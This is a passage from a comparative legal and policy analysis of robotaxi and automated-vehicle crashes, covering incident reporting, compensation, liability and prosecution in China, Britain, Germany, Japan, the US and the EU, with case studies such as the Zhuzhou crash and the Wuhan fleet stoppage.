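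| Software update that corrects a safety defect (2025 ministry notice) | Carmaker, to the market regulator | Before the recall begins | Defect and remedy | 1% to 10% of the vehicles' value for concealing the defect | Recall notice |

Suppose a robotaxi in a demonstration seriously injures a cyclist at 10 a.m. on a Monday. The company should call the police at once. If the crash counts as a work accident and the head of the company hears about it immediately, the report to emergency officials is due by 11 a.m. Under the association's draft, police should receive the raw data by noon, or by 10 a.m. on Tuesday at the latest. The 2021 rules also require a report to the city or province by Tuesday morning. The company would then give the police its own analysis by Thursday.

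If the system caused the crash, the company's analysis would have to explain how the system made its decisions, whether it had a defect and what other vehicles or situations the problem might affect. If management was at fault, the company would have to explain that too. The template also has a space for how the company handled public opinion. Police would compare the report with the video and vehicle data to check that it was truthful and complete.

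The rules for other vehicles are less detailed. Under the pilot for production-ready Level 3 and Level 4 cars, the company running them is expected to monitor them in real time and take responsibility for accidents, according to the law firm Han Kun's *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读* (2023). For driver assistance, the 2025 notice gives regulators information about defects and software updates. A crash may be the first sign of a defect, but the public receives a recall notice only after the carmaker or regulator has identified the problem.

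Cities add some duties of their own. Shanghai's 15-minute rule gets company staff to a stranded vehicle quickly. Beijing's annual public report would be a good place to publish crash figures, but most of the reports in the table go only to officials.

### The Zhuzhou crash

On 6 December 2025, a Hello robotaxi hit two pedestrians at a crossing in Zhuzhou, Hunan province. Bystanders and police lifted the car to free one of them. A hospital confirmed that both were in intensive care, according to The Wire China's *A Slow but Steady Acceleration*. Caixin's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025) cites an industry insider who said it might be the first known robotaxi crash in China to cause serious injuries.

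The cause remained uncertain. Zhou and Lin reported in *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger* that residents said several days of street-sprinkling had left the roads slippery. Police had not yet issued a finding on fault. Zhang reported in *Robotaxi of Ant-Backed Hellobike Hits Two Pedestrians in China's Zhuzhou* that Hello had suspended its service in the city and that its customer service said the company was cooperating with the investigation.

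Police later collected evidence from Hello and commissioned technical tests of the vehicle, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1538* (2026). The service was still suspended as of that entry, dated June 2026. In September, 赵's *哈啰Robotaxi再获1亿美元融资* (2026) reported that the city had suspended all driverless vehicles after the crash. Neither account reports a decision on responsibility.

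Under the ordinary time limits, the police should have finished their determination by about the end of February 2026, even if the appraisal took the full 60 days. A repeat appraisal or a criminal investigation could have delayed it. The police may also have finished it without publishing it, since they are only required to give it to the parties.

If the pedestrians were using the crossing properly, their compensation does not depend on the technical cause. The lawyer You Yunting told Zhou and Lin that the operating platform would be liable if police held the robotaxi at fault. He thought technology suppliers could also be liable if they knowingly deployed a defective system, but that victims would struggle to prove this because they can rarely obtain the internal data needed.

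Hello may not control all of those data. The AI Incident Database identifies the vehicle as a Baidu Apollo RT6 but lists Baidu's involvement only as an allegation. If Baidu supplied the car and its driving system, police would need records from both companies. Under Article 98 of the draft, Baidu would have a duty to cooperate as the manufacturer, but Hello would have that duty only if it was acting for Baidu.

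An earlier collision suggests how reporting might prevent injuries. A passenger said that on 28 November, about a week before the crash, her Hello robotaxi hit another vehicle in Zhuzhou and drove on roughly 200 metres to her destination. She noticed no sign of remote control, but customer service later told her that a safety operator had intervened. The company's logs should show whether one did.

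Under the association's three-day deadline, the police would have received an analysis of that collision by 3 December. With only monthly reports, they might not have learned of it until after the two pedestrians were in hospital. An earlier report might not have prevented the second crash, which may have had a different cause, but it would have given officials a chance to ask why the car did not stop.

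Other crashes in Hunan have led to much fuller public reports. In March 2024 a bus and a lorry collided in Yongzhou, leaving three people with fractures and 30 with minor injuries. The city government's report, *永州冷水滩“3·7”一般道路交通事故调查报告*, set out how the crash happened, who was responsible and what should change. The Nan'an district government's investigation team in Chongqing did the same after a crash that killed one person in August 2025. Its report, *南岸南坪“8·26”一般道路交通事故调查报告*, covers the company's safety management and how well the regulators had done their jobs, as well as the driver and the vehicle.

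Both governments acted under work-safety law, which can also apply to a company running a robotaxi service. Zhuzhou could therefore commission and publish a similar investigation without waiting for the draft revision. The published report would be more useful than a finding of responsibility alone, because other cities could use it to check whether their fleets had the same problem.

### The Wuhan stoppage

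On the night of 31 March 2026, around 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, including elevated ones. Kim (2026), in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, reports that some passengers were stuck inside for a long time and that the emergency-call function failed in some vehicles. Other cars reportedly ran into the stationary robotaxis.

According to BBC's *Mass robotaxi malfunction halts traffic in Chinese city*, police attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction" and said the cause was still under investigation. No injuries were reported. In July, Kim still described the police finding as provisional. "System malfunction" could mean a failed network connection, a faulty software update or a problem at a data centre. Each would need a different fix, and a competitor reading the finding could not tell whether its own fleet was at risk.

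The regulatory response was much clearer than the explanation for the outage. Smy, citing Bloomberg, reported in *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* that the authorities had suspended Apollo Go, stopped issuing new permits nationwide and barred other operators from expanding their fleets until the incident had been analysed. On 23 July, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that robotaxi authorisations were in force again after several months. Neither the freeze nor its end decided whether Baidu owed anyone compensation.

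Most crash rules are poorly suited to an event like this. If no vehicle hits anything, the police have no collision to assign responsibility for. The association's 24-hour rule covers "major social impact", but only in connection with traffic crashes. Each car's recorder might show only a correct minimum risk manoeuvre. The fault may be in a service that all the cars share, and investigators would not find it by examining one vehicle.

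Kim cites a similar point from the technology publication 36Kr, that a stop that is safe for one car can be dangerous when dozens stop at once. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London, told the BBC that driverless vehicles might be safer on average and still go wrong in completely new ways. A reporting rule for fleets should therefore cover the simultaneous failure of several vehicles, even if nobody is hurt. It should also cover failed emergency calls, since the recorder data in the association's draft do not include them.

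If another driver had been hurt hitting a stopped robotaxi, the police would have had to consider that driver's speed and attention as well as the robotaxi's position and warning lights. The common cause of the robotaxis stopping would still matter, because many such drivers might have claims and could reasonably expect one technical investigation whose findings they could all use.

### The trapped hand in Shenzhen

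On 3 October 2026, a door closed on a passenger's hand as people were getting into a Pony.ai robotaxi in Shenzhen. Police reviewed the video and called the incident an accidental event, not a traffic accident, according to Gasgoo's *Hand Caught in Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Pony.ai said that another passenger had closed the door, that the car was stationary, and that its driving system was not performing any driving task. The injury was minor, and online rumours that the passenger had lost a finger were false.

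The police description does not settle the legal issue. Current law defines a traffic accident as an event in which a vehicle on the road causes injury or damage through fault or by accident, so an accidental event can still be a traffic accident. Article 11 of the draft revision treats a temporary stop on the road as part of driving there. In the Fengxian case, the court applied the motor-vehicle rules after a passenger opened a stationary car's door into a cyclist's path.

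The Shenzhen police could reply that the Fengxian cyclist was using the road, whereas this passenger was getting into a car when a fellow passenger closed the door. Hardly anyone would call the same incident in a parked private car a traffic accident. The distinction is reasonable, but it would be harder to defend if the robotaxi's own motor had closed the door.

If the event is not classified as a traffic accident, the passenger can still bring some claims. She could argue that the carrier's responsibility for her safety had begun when she started to board, or claim against the person who closed the door. But police do not have to issue an accident determination, and the injury may not appear in traffic statistics.

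Gasgoo gives mostly Pony.ai's side. It says that the passenger panicked and did not try the rear door handle, which was working, and that a deliberate safety feature prevents passengers from opening the driver's door from outside. This explanation may well be correct, since the police had seen the full video. A regulator might still want to know how often passengers panic and whether clearer instructions would help, but it could learn this only if companies also reported injuries that were not traffic accidents.

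### What outsiders can learn about injury rates

To calculate an injury rate, a researcher needs the number of people injured and the distance the vehicles covered. The distance is easier to find, although the national total of over 220 million test kilometres combines vehicles with and without a safety operator, and roads of very different difficulty. There is no matching public list of injuries.

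Gasgoo reports that robotaxis in Shenzhen have a much lower rate of "liability accidents" per 10,000 kilometres than conventional taxis and ride-hailing cars, but it gives no figures. The phrase usually means crashes for which the vehicle's side is responsible. Such a rate can help insurers set prices, but it does not measure how often people get hurt. It would include the Beijing lane change, in which nobody was hurt, but not the trapped hand, and it would include the Zhuzhou crash only if the police held the robotaxi responsible.

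Suppose a fleet drives 10 million kilometres, has ten injury crashes and is at fault in two of them. Its liability rate is 0.2 crashes per million kilometres and its injury rate is 1. If taxis on the same roads have a liability rate of 0.5 and an injury rate of 0.9, the fleet looks much safer on the first measure and slightly more dangerous on the second. Both results could be accurate. For example, the robotaxis might brake so abruptly that other drivers often run into them, and police usually blame the driver behind in such crashes.

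Counting deaths alone would take too long to show whether autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers. Suppose human drivers cause 10 deaths per billion kilometres on comparable roads. By a common statistical rule, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without a death before a researcher could conclude with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. That is more than all the test driving in China so far. Injuries are more frequent, so good injury data could show a difference much sooner.

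Without official figures, outsiders have to collect incidents from news reports and videos. They are more likely to find dramatic events, such as the Wuhan stoppage or the Apollo Go robotaxi that fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger in August 2025, than a cyclist's broken wrist on a quiet street. A lack of reported injuries in a city therefore does not show that its robotaxis are safe, because injuries may have gone unreported.

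### Confidential and public reporting

The best argument for confidential reporting is that companies will admit more. An engineer may be more willing to tell a regulator that a car nearly hit a child if the report will not become a headline or evidence in a lawsuit. Aviation regulators have long used confidential reporting to learn about mistakes that caused no harm. Reports of near misses are especially valuable for driving software because the same error could occur in every car that runs it.

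Confidentiality also protects passengers' privacy and the details of how a system works. Published crash figures can mislead too, because a company that operates in crowded city centres may have more crashes than one on empty suburban roads, even if its software is better. The false rumour about the severed finger shows how quickly people online can exaggerate a minor incident.

But confidential reports do not help victims, and outsiders cannot check whether regulators are acting on them. A city that has invested heavily in a robotaxi company may be reluctant to suspend its service. Publishing the reports would let residents compare cities and let other companies check their own vehicles for the reported faults. It would also help careful operators, because a company gains little from a good safety record that outsiders cannot verify. The analyst Chen Liteng told 赵 that investors were paying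 more attention to safety data and less to fleet size alone. He also thought that the Zhuzhou crash would make cities more cautious about approving trials.

Secrecy did not protect the industry after the Wuhan stoppage either. The freeze that followed reportedly kept companies that had nothing to do with the stoppage from expanding for months. An early, specific explanation might have let regulators limit the freeze to fleets with the same weakness.

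Confidential reporting and public disclosure can work together because they suit different information. Companies could report near misses, source code and detailed sensor data confidentially. For every injury, the authorities could publish the date, district, driving mode, software version, severity and police finding, without naming the victim. These records should include injuries during boarding and collisions the robotaxi was not responsible for. Companies would also have to publish the distance they drove each month, separately for vehicles with and without a safety operator. American regulators already publish individual crash reports.

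Chinese cities decide which companies may run trials on their roads, so they could make publication of incident reports a condition of each permit without a new national law.

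## The same crash under British, German, Japanese, American and EU law

The comparison below uses the robotaxi from the compensation example, which has nobody at the wheel and belongs to its operating company. The robotaxi hits a pedestrian whose losses total 1 million yuan. The losses stay the same in every country, although foreign courts would value the injuries differently.

### How much of the British scheme is in force

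Britain has two statutes on self-driving vehicles. The liability rules of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 have been in force since April 2021, but they cover only vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds rules on authorisation, licensing and penalties, but most of it is not yet in force.

The transport secretary cannot authorise a vehicle under the 2024 Act until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The British government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) opened a consultation on a draft statement in June, and the consultation closed on 9 September. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

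The rules on permits for driverless passenger services came first. They took effect on 15 May 2026, and applications for a pilot scheme opened a week later, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service in September without using one of these permits. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, which legally need a human driver. A photograph in the Associated Press's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets as Europe weighs more* (2026) shows the driver holding their hands ready to intervene.

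If one of those cars hit the pedestrian today, a British court would probably first consider whether the driver was negligent. The British results below assume a driverless car under the full scheme.

### Who pays the pedestrian

Under the 2018 Act, the British insurer is directly liable. The pedestrian has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but not that anyone was careless. Compulsory cover for injuries has no upper limit. If the pedestrian was partly to blame, the court reduces the payment as in any other injury claim, treating the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's own fault. Chinese judges also have to weigh a pedestrian's carelessness against a machine's driving, but they have no statutory rule for doing so.

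Under section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act, a vehicle's keeper (*Halter*) is liable for injuries from the vehicle's operation even if nobody made a mistake. The keeper is whoever runs the vehicle at their own expense and decides how it is used, which here is the operating company. Force majeure is a defence, but it requires an extraordinary external event, so a software error would not qualify. Liability without fault is capped at 5 million euros per accident for death and injury, or 10 million if an automated function was in use. A victim who proves fault can claim more. The pedestrian can also claim directly from the keeper's insurer, and the compulsory insurance must cover at least 7.5 million euros.

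Japan's Automobile Liability Security Act of 1955 places liability on whoever puts a car into operation for their own benefit. Courts ask who controls the operation and who profits from it, which is nearly the same test Chinese courts use. That person can avoid paying for an injury only by proving that they and the driver took due care, that the victim or another outsider was at fault, and that the car had no defect or malfunction. Hardly anyone can prove all three, so lawyers often call the rule near-strict liability. In 2018, a study group at Japan's transport ministry recommended keeping the rule for automated cars up to Level 4.

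Japan's compulsory insurance pays up to 40 million yen for permanent disability, roughly ten times the Chinese limit. Japan's limits apply to each victim, while China's apply to each crash. The Japanese insurer reduces the payment for the victim's carelessness only if the victim was at least 70% at fault.

In the United States, the outcome depends on the state. The pedestrian normally sues the operating company for negligence, the manufacturer for a defect, or both. California requires automated-vehicle companies to have $5 million of insurance or equivalent security. A California court would reduce the damages by 30% if the pedestrian was 30% at fault. In Alabama, which still follows an old common-law rule, the same pedestrian would usually receive nothing.

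| Place | Pedestrian 30% at fault | Only the pedestrian at fault | Neither at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 759,400 yuan | Up to 117,820 yuan | 1,000,000 yuan |
| Britain (full scheme) | 700,000 | Probably nothing | 1,000,000 if the car caused the crash |
| Germany | About 700,000 | Nothing to about 250,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Japan | 700,000 or more | Nothing | 1,000,000 |
| California | 700,000 | Nothing | Nothing without proof of a defect |
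| Alabama | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing without proof of a defect |

The middle column gives a range for Germany because courts there sometimes make the keeper bear a fifth or a quarter of the loss, for the danger that any moving car creates, but none of it if the pedestrian was grossly careless. China's payment of up to 10% works in a similar way.

The laws differ more when the car is a private Level 3 model. If the commuter's car hits someone while the commuter is answering emails, a victim in Germany claims from the keeper's insurer and a victim in Britain claims from the car's insurer, and neither has to establish who was driving. Under Chinese national law, the victim still has to work out who the motor-vehicle party is. The British insurer must also compensate the person in the driver's seat, unless the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the car start driving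 itself. Chinese insurers have no clear rule on that person's injuries.

### When the victim is in another car

Suppose the robotaxi's software makes an error that nobody could have prevented, and the car hits another motorist who did nothing wrong. The motorist's losses are also 1 million yuan. In China, if a court decides that the robotaxi's side was not at fault, the motorist receives only 19,800 yuan unless a defect is proved.

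In Britain, the insurer would owe the full million because the 2018 Act protects motorists and pedestrians. The Japanese rule also covers anyone the car injures, and the operating company's defence fails if the car malfunctioned.

In collisions between vehicles, German law makes an exception for an accident that even an ideal driver could not have avoided, unless the cause was a fault in the vehicle or a failure of its equipment. The robotaxi's keeper therefore could not use the exception here, but the other motorist could use it to avoid having their compensation reduced for the risk their own car created.

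A Chinese court could narrow this gap by judging how the robotaxi drove rather than whether anyone was careless, but the statutes of the other three countries do not depend on a court making that choice.

### Recovering the money from the manufacturer

An insurer or operating company that has paid the pedestrian will want to recover the money from whoever made the faulty software. Section 5 of the British Act gives the insurer an express right of recourse by making anyone else who was liable to the victim liable to the insurer to the same extent. The insurer must still show that the manufacturer was liable to the victim. To the extent the policy allows, the insurer can also recover from an insured person who made software changes the policy prohibited or failed to install an update they should have known was safety-critical.

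The European Union has gone further in making such claims winnable. It adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, so a German fleet will contain cars under two sets of rules for years. A later software update that substantially modifies an older car could bring it under the new rules.

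The directive treats software as a product, however the supplier delivers it, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also covers digital services that a product needs to function, such as a continuous feed of traffic data. A supplier of remote route guidance would find it much harder than in China to argue that it sold only a service. The pedestrian can sue the software company as well as the carmaker.

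The victim still has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier in several situations:

- **Disclosure.** If the victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- **Safety rules.** The court presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered.
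- **Obvious malfunction.** The court also presumes a defect if the harm came from an obvious malfunction in normal use. A robotaxi that drives into a clearly visible pedestrian on a dry road is a good example.
- **Complexity.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. The last one would help the claimant most in a case like the three-vehicle crash in heavy rain, where a Chinese court might well leave the burden of proof on the claimant. Carmakers have objected that almost any dispute about AI is technically complex, so a presumption meant for exceptional cases could become routine. Claimants must still show likelihood, which limits this risk, but courts will have to decide how much evidence that takes.

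Under the directive, a manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect did not exist when the product went on the market, but not if the defect came from software or an update under its control, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. An EU carmaker would therefore have no defence for the 2027 update that made a car worse at recognising cyclists, whereas a Chinese carmaker would have one on a literal reading of Chinese law.

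The directive does not govern who pays first. EU motor insurance law requires every member state to make motor insurance compulsory and to let victims claim directly against the insurer. An insurer that has paid a victim can then bring the victim's product claim if national law transfers that claim to the insurer.

A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people who had to prove that a company using AI was at fault. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence and presumed that the fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal makes little difference to the pedestrian in Berlin, since the keeper must pay even when not at fault. It matters more for claims against a company that supervised an AI system badly, in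 fields with no equivalent of the keeper.

Japan's Product Liability Act also does not require proof of fault, but it covers only physical goods. It therefore covers software in a car, as part of the car, but not software sold separately. China has no express rule on this, but its position is likely close to Japan's.

### The Benavides verdict

American law relies more on manufacturers' liability than the others do, and the best-known case concerns driver assistance. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

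In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. It awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The compensation is Tesla's third of about $129 million in losses. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it (Jenkins, *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026).

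Tesla appealed. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, summarises the three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a restriction to stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one, a camera to check that McGee was watching the road, and brakes that reacted to obstacles outside the car's lane.

The brief objects that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a design by what the industry knew when the product was made, and ordinary buyers did not expect these features. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance functions. Braking for objects outside the lane might have caused false alarms and rear-end collisions.

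The objection about braking is serious because the alternative design has a real drawback. It is less convincing when applied to where Autopilot could operate. Florida's test is whether a product is safe when people use it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and it is easy to foresee that a driver will trust an assistance system too much. The comparable duty in Article 96 of China's draft revision would not cover Level 2 systems.

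The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the appeals court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, if the court does neither, they want it to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla would then owe about 170 million dollars in total. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

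A Chinese court could also divide the loss between McGee and Tesla under the Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinion. Punitive damages near $200 million would be very unlikely. In a robotaxi crash, the manufacturer couldn't use Tesla's most effective argument, that the driver was looking for a phone, because there would be no driver.

Britain's marketing rules aim to prevent this kind of overconfidence. From 7 January 2027, companies may use terms such as "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous driving" in marketing to British users only for vehicles that the government has listed or authorised. Simmons & Simmons explain that a separate offence covers any business communication likely to mislead people about what a car can do. A name such as "Autopilot" is not on the protected list but could fall under that offence. China's false-advertising rules and the draft's Article 102 have the same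 aim but do not list restricted terms.

### Who answers for the red light

If the robotaxi ran a red light before it hit the pedestrian, China's draft Article 97 would make the manufacturer or importer answer to the police. Britain's 2024 Act gives the equivalent role to the "authorised self-driving entity", a company, such as the carmaker or software developer, that must be responsible for the vehicle's driving throughout its authorisation. A separate licensed operator handles problems during journeys with no responsible person on board.

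British officials will find that the car committed a violation if a person in control would have committed one by driving the same way. They can then order the company to prevent similar violations, fine it, or suspend the vehicle's authorisation. The government has yet to set the maximum fine, which it can link to turnover. Officials can also order the company to compensate road users who suffered a loss. They cannot use these powers against the self-driving entity if the operator's breach of its licensing rules was the sole cause of the violation. Article 97 does not distinguish between the manufacturer and the company running the car.

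The British Act also settles the question about handovers that the Chinese draft leaves open. Under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car is not guilty of an offence for how the car drives itself. That protection lasts through a takeover request until the time allowed for taking over runs out. It continues after that if the violation happens because the car did not deal safely with the person's failure to respond, which its authorisation requires it to do.

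If the commuter takes control one second before the stop line, the commuter would be responsible under China's draft because the function is off. In Britain, the commuter would commit no offence if the car had made the violation unavoidable and they then drove as a careful and competent driver would. The commuter would have to prove that the system had been in charge, so the car's records would still matter. The immunity covers the manner of driving and does not excuse being drunk.

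Since 1 July 2026, a police officer in California who sees an automated vehicle break a traffic rule can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers or gives it to a company representative at the scene, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The manufacturer then has 72 hours to send it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, or 24 hours if the officer marks the driving as dangerous.

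The notice carries no fine, according to Wheelfront. The department investigates and can restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company does not fix the problem, according to The Washington Times (2026). The restrictions can apply to fleet size, area, speed or weather, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Officers have to see the violation, though, and a large fleet could commit many that nobody sees. Other states have their own rules. A 2017 Texas law, for example, treats the owner of the driving system as the vehicle's operator when the vehicle breaks a traffic rule.

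Germany and Japan have no close equivalent of Article 97. German law on driverless vehicles, in force since 2021, requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly and is not its driver. If the software runs a red light and the supervisor did nothing wrong, the police may have nobody to fine, and officials would have to act through the vehicle's operating permit. The keeper's compulsory insurance must cover the supervisor's own liability, whereas standard Chinese insurance terms do not clearly cover a remote operator.

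In Japan, a driverless service has needed a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission since April 2023. The permit holder must appoint someone to supervise the vehicles, on board or remotely. The commission can give instructions after a violation, and suspend or revoke the permit.

Japan also gives the supervisor the duties a driver would normally have after a crash, which are to call the emergency services if necessary, send staff to the scene and inform the police. Article 85 of the Chinese draft still gives comparable duties to "the driver", even if the vehicle has no driver.

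### Who can be prosecuted

Nobody was driving the robotaxi, so prosecutors in all these countries would have to look for wrongdoing by another person or a company. Take again the maintenance supervisor who sent the car out knowing that a camera had failed, and suppose the pedestrian died.

German prosecutors could charge the supervisor with negligent homicide, which carries up to five years in prison. They could not charge the company, because German criminal law applies only to individuals. But if a manager committed the offence, the authorities could fine the company up to 5 million euros for negligence or 10 million for intent. Japan's closest offence, professional negligence causing death, also carries up to five years and applies only to individuals. China's offence of causing a major accident at work is similar.

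Britain can convict companies of corporate manslaughter if senior managers' failings played a substantial part in a gross breach of duty. One careless maintenance supervisor would not be enough. The 2024 Act adds offences aimed at running these services:

- A person or company that runs a driverless car without the required authorisation and licensed oversight, and causes a death, can face the offence of "causing death by using a road vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight". An individual can receive a life sentence.
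- A regulated company that gives the government false safety information, or withholds information it must provide, also commits an offence. Individuals can go to prison for up to five years.
- That maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have shown a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

If the regulations require it, the company must nominate an individual to be responsible for safety information. If the company commits an information offence, that individual is also guilty unless they took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers are guilty if they agreed to the offence. The company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

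These offences punish hiding a danger rather than creating an unforeseeable one, so they are close to Pi Yong's proposed offence of refusing to carry out safety duties. Britain's approach is easier to apply because prosecutors can compare what the company knew with what it told the regulator.

American prosecutors can charge companies. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, but the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

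The other case involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the state took away Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video before the part that showed the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. It never regained permission to run cars without a driver, and GM closed the service.

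### What companies report and what the public can read

The United States publishes the most about individual crashes. A 2021 federal order requires companies to report crashes involving automated-driving systems. In June 2025, regulators extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. A crash counts if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company must still report it if the system switched itself off just before the crash.

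In October 2021, one of Pony.ai's test cars in California hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down, according to the Assembly. Small rounding errors had caused the software to register the car as being in the wrong place. Pony.ai lost its driverless permit and recalled the three affected cars.

The Assembly counted 218 injury crashes and two deaths in the federal reports from 2021 to June 2026. Of the injury crashes, 183 caused minor injuries and seven serious ones. These are counts, not rates, and the automated car did not necessarily cause the crash. The Assembly also cites research finding that 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Many of these would not count as "liability accidents" in Chinese figures.

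California now requires reports that would have been useful after the Wuhan stoppage. Companies must report each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve or drive it, and must state how long it was there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars stopped at the same time. The Assembly says the department had previously learned of such events only from social media and the news. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and left Waymo robotaxis stopped on the roads. California also requires companies to report their total mileage.

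A draft bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would replace the federal order with a national database of serious crashes and require quarterly mileage reports for at least five years, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. States could use the database but could not demand reports that it already covers. Researchers would gain better mileage data but could lose reports of less serious crashes.

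The bill would also require manufacturers to write a safety case, but no regulator would have to approve it before the cars went on the road. States could no longer ban the sale of systems with a safety case, though Sidley thinks they might keep the power to revoke operating licences. A separate draft bill would let companies deploy up to 90,000 vehicles a year that do not meet ordinary federal safety standards, compared with 2,500 now. Neither draft would create a federal rule on who compensates the pedestrian.

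Britain's full scheme will require an annual public report on how automated vehicles perform, but the 2024 Act does not require every crash to be made public. Officials must have ways to find and investigate incidents, and can compel companies to provide information and compel their staff to answer questions. The Act also creates inspectors who look for safety lessons without assigning blame.

Germany gives victims better access to data than China does. The keeper of a driverless vehicle must store data about accidents and near misses, and someone with an injury claim can demand the data they need to pursue it. Neither German law nor the EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles require companies to report each crash publicly. Under the EU rules, manufacturers report safety problems to officials.

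Japan has published explanations of some incidents. In October 2023 a driverless vehicle in Eiheiji touched a parked bicycle. Nobody was hurt, but the service stopped for months. Officials explained that the recognition software had not been trained on enough images of unattended bicycles. With that explanation, other companies could check their own software for the same problem, which they could not do after the Wuhan stoppage.

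### Where China is stricter and where it is weaker

China regulates cars more strictly than the United States before they reach the road. A manufacturer needs approval for a Level 3 or Level 4 model and will have to meet a mandatory safety standard, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. China also treats careless pedestrians more generously than Britain, Japan or California, because the motor-vehicle party may owe up to 10% even when it is not at fault. If the draft passes, it will make manufacturers responsible for traffic violations more clearly than German or Japanese law does.

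The weakest part of China's compensation rules is the fault rule for collisions between vehicles, followed by the low compulsory insurance limits. A family with a privately owned Level 3 car would also be better off in Germany or Britain, where the law specifies whose insurer pays. China gives victims no direct right to crash data and does not require crash reports to be published. The fine a manufacturer might face under Article 97 is trivial compared with a British penalty linked to turnover or a restriction on a Californian fleet.

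Some differences are mostly a matter of wording. A company that owns and runs its robotaxis will usually have to pay the injured pedestrian, whether the law calls it the motor-vehicle party, the keeper or the person who profits from the car's operation. The Chinese standard requires a system to match a "competent and attentive" human driver, and the British Act refers to "careful and competent" drivers, but a car that met one description would almost certainly meet the other.

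Britain's scheme would be most useful to China as a model for rules on handovers and safety information, because the Chinese draft already includes a manufacturer that could be given those duties. For compensation, adopting Germany's keeper rule would require less change to Chinese law than adopting Britain's insurer rule. The legislature could give motorists hit by an automated car the protection that blameless pedestrians already have, and require the owner or operating company to pay.

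| Place | Who pays the pedestrian first | Who may bear the loss in the end | Who answers for the red light | Who can be prosecuted | What companies report and officials publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Compulsory insurer, then commercial insurer, then motor-vehicle party | Manufacturer, if there was a defect | Manufacturer or importer (draft); local rules vary now | Individuals; companies mainly for substandard products | Reports to police and regulators; no general duty to publish crashes |
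| Britain (full scheme) | Insurer | Manufacturer or another liable party, through express recourse | Authorised self-driving entity, unless the operator's breach was the whole cause | Individuals and companies | Information to the government; annual public report |
| Germany | Keeper's insurer | Manufacturer, under product liability law | Possibly nobody, unless a person breached their own duty | Individuals; companies can face regulatory fines | Stored data for officials and claimants; no duty to publish each crash |
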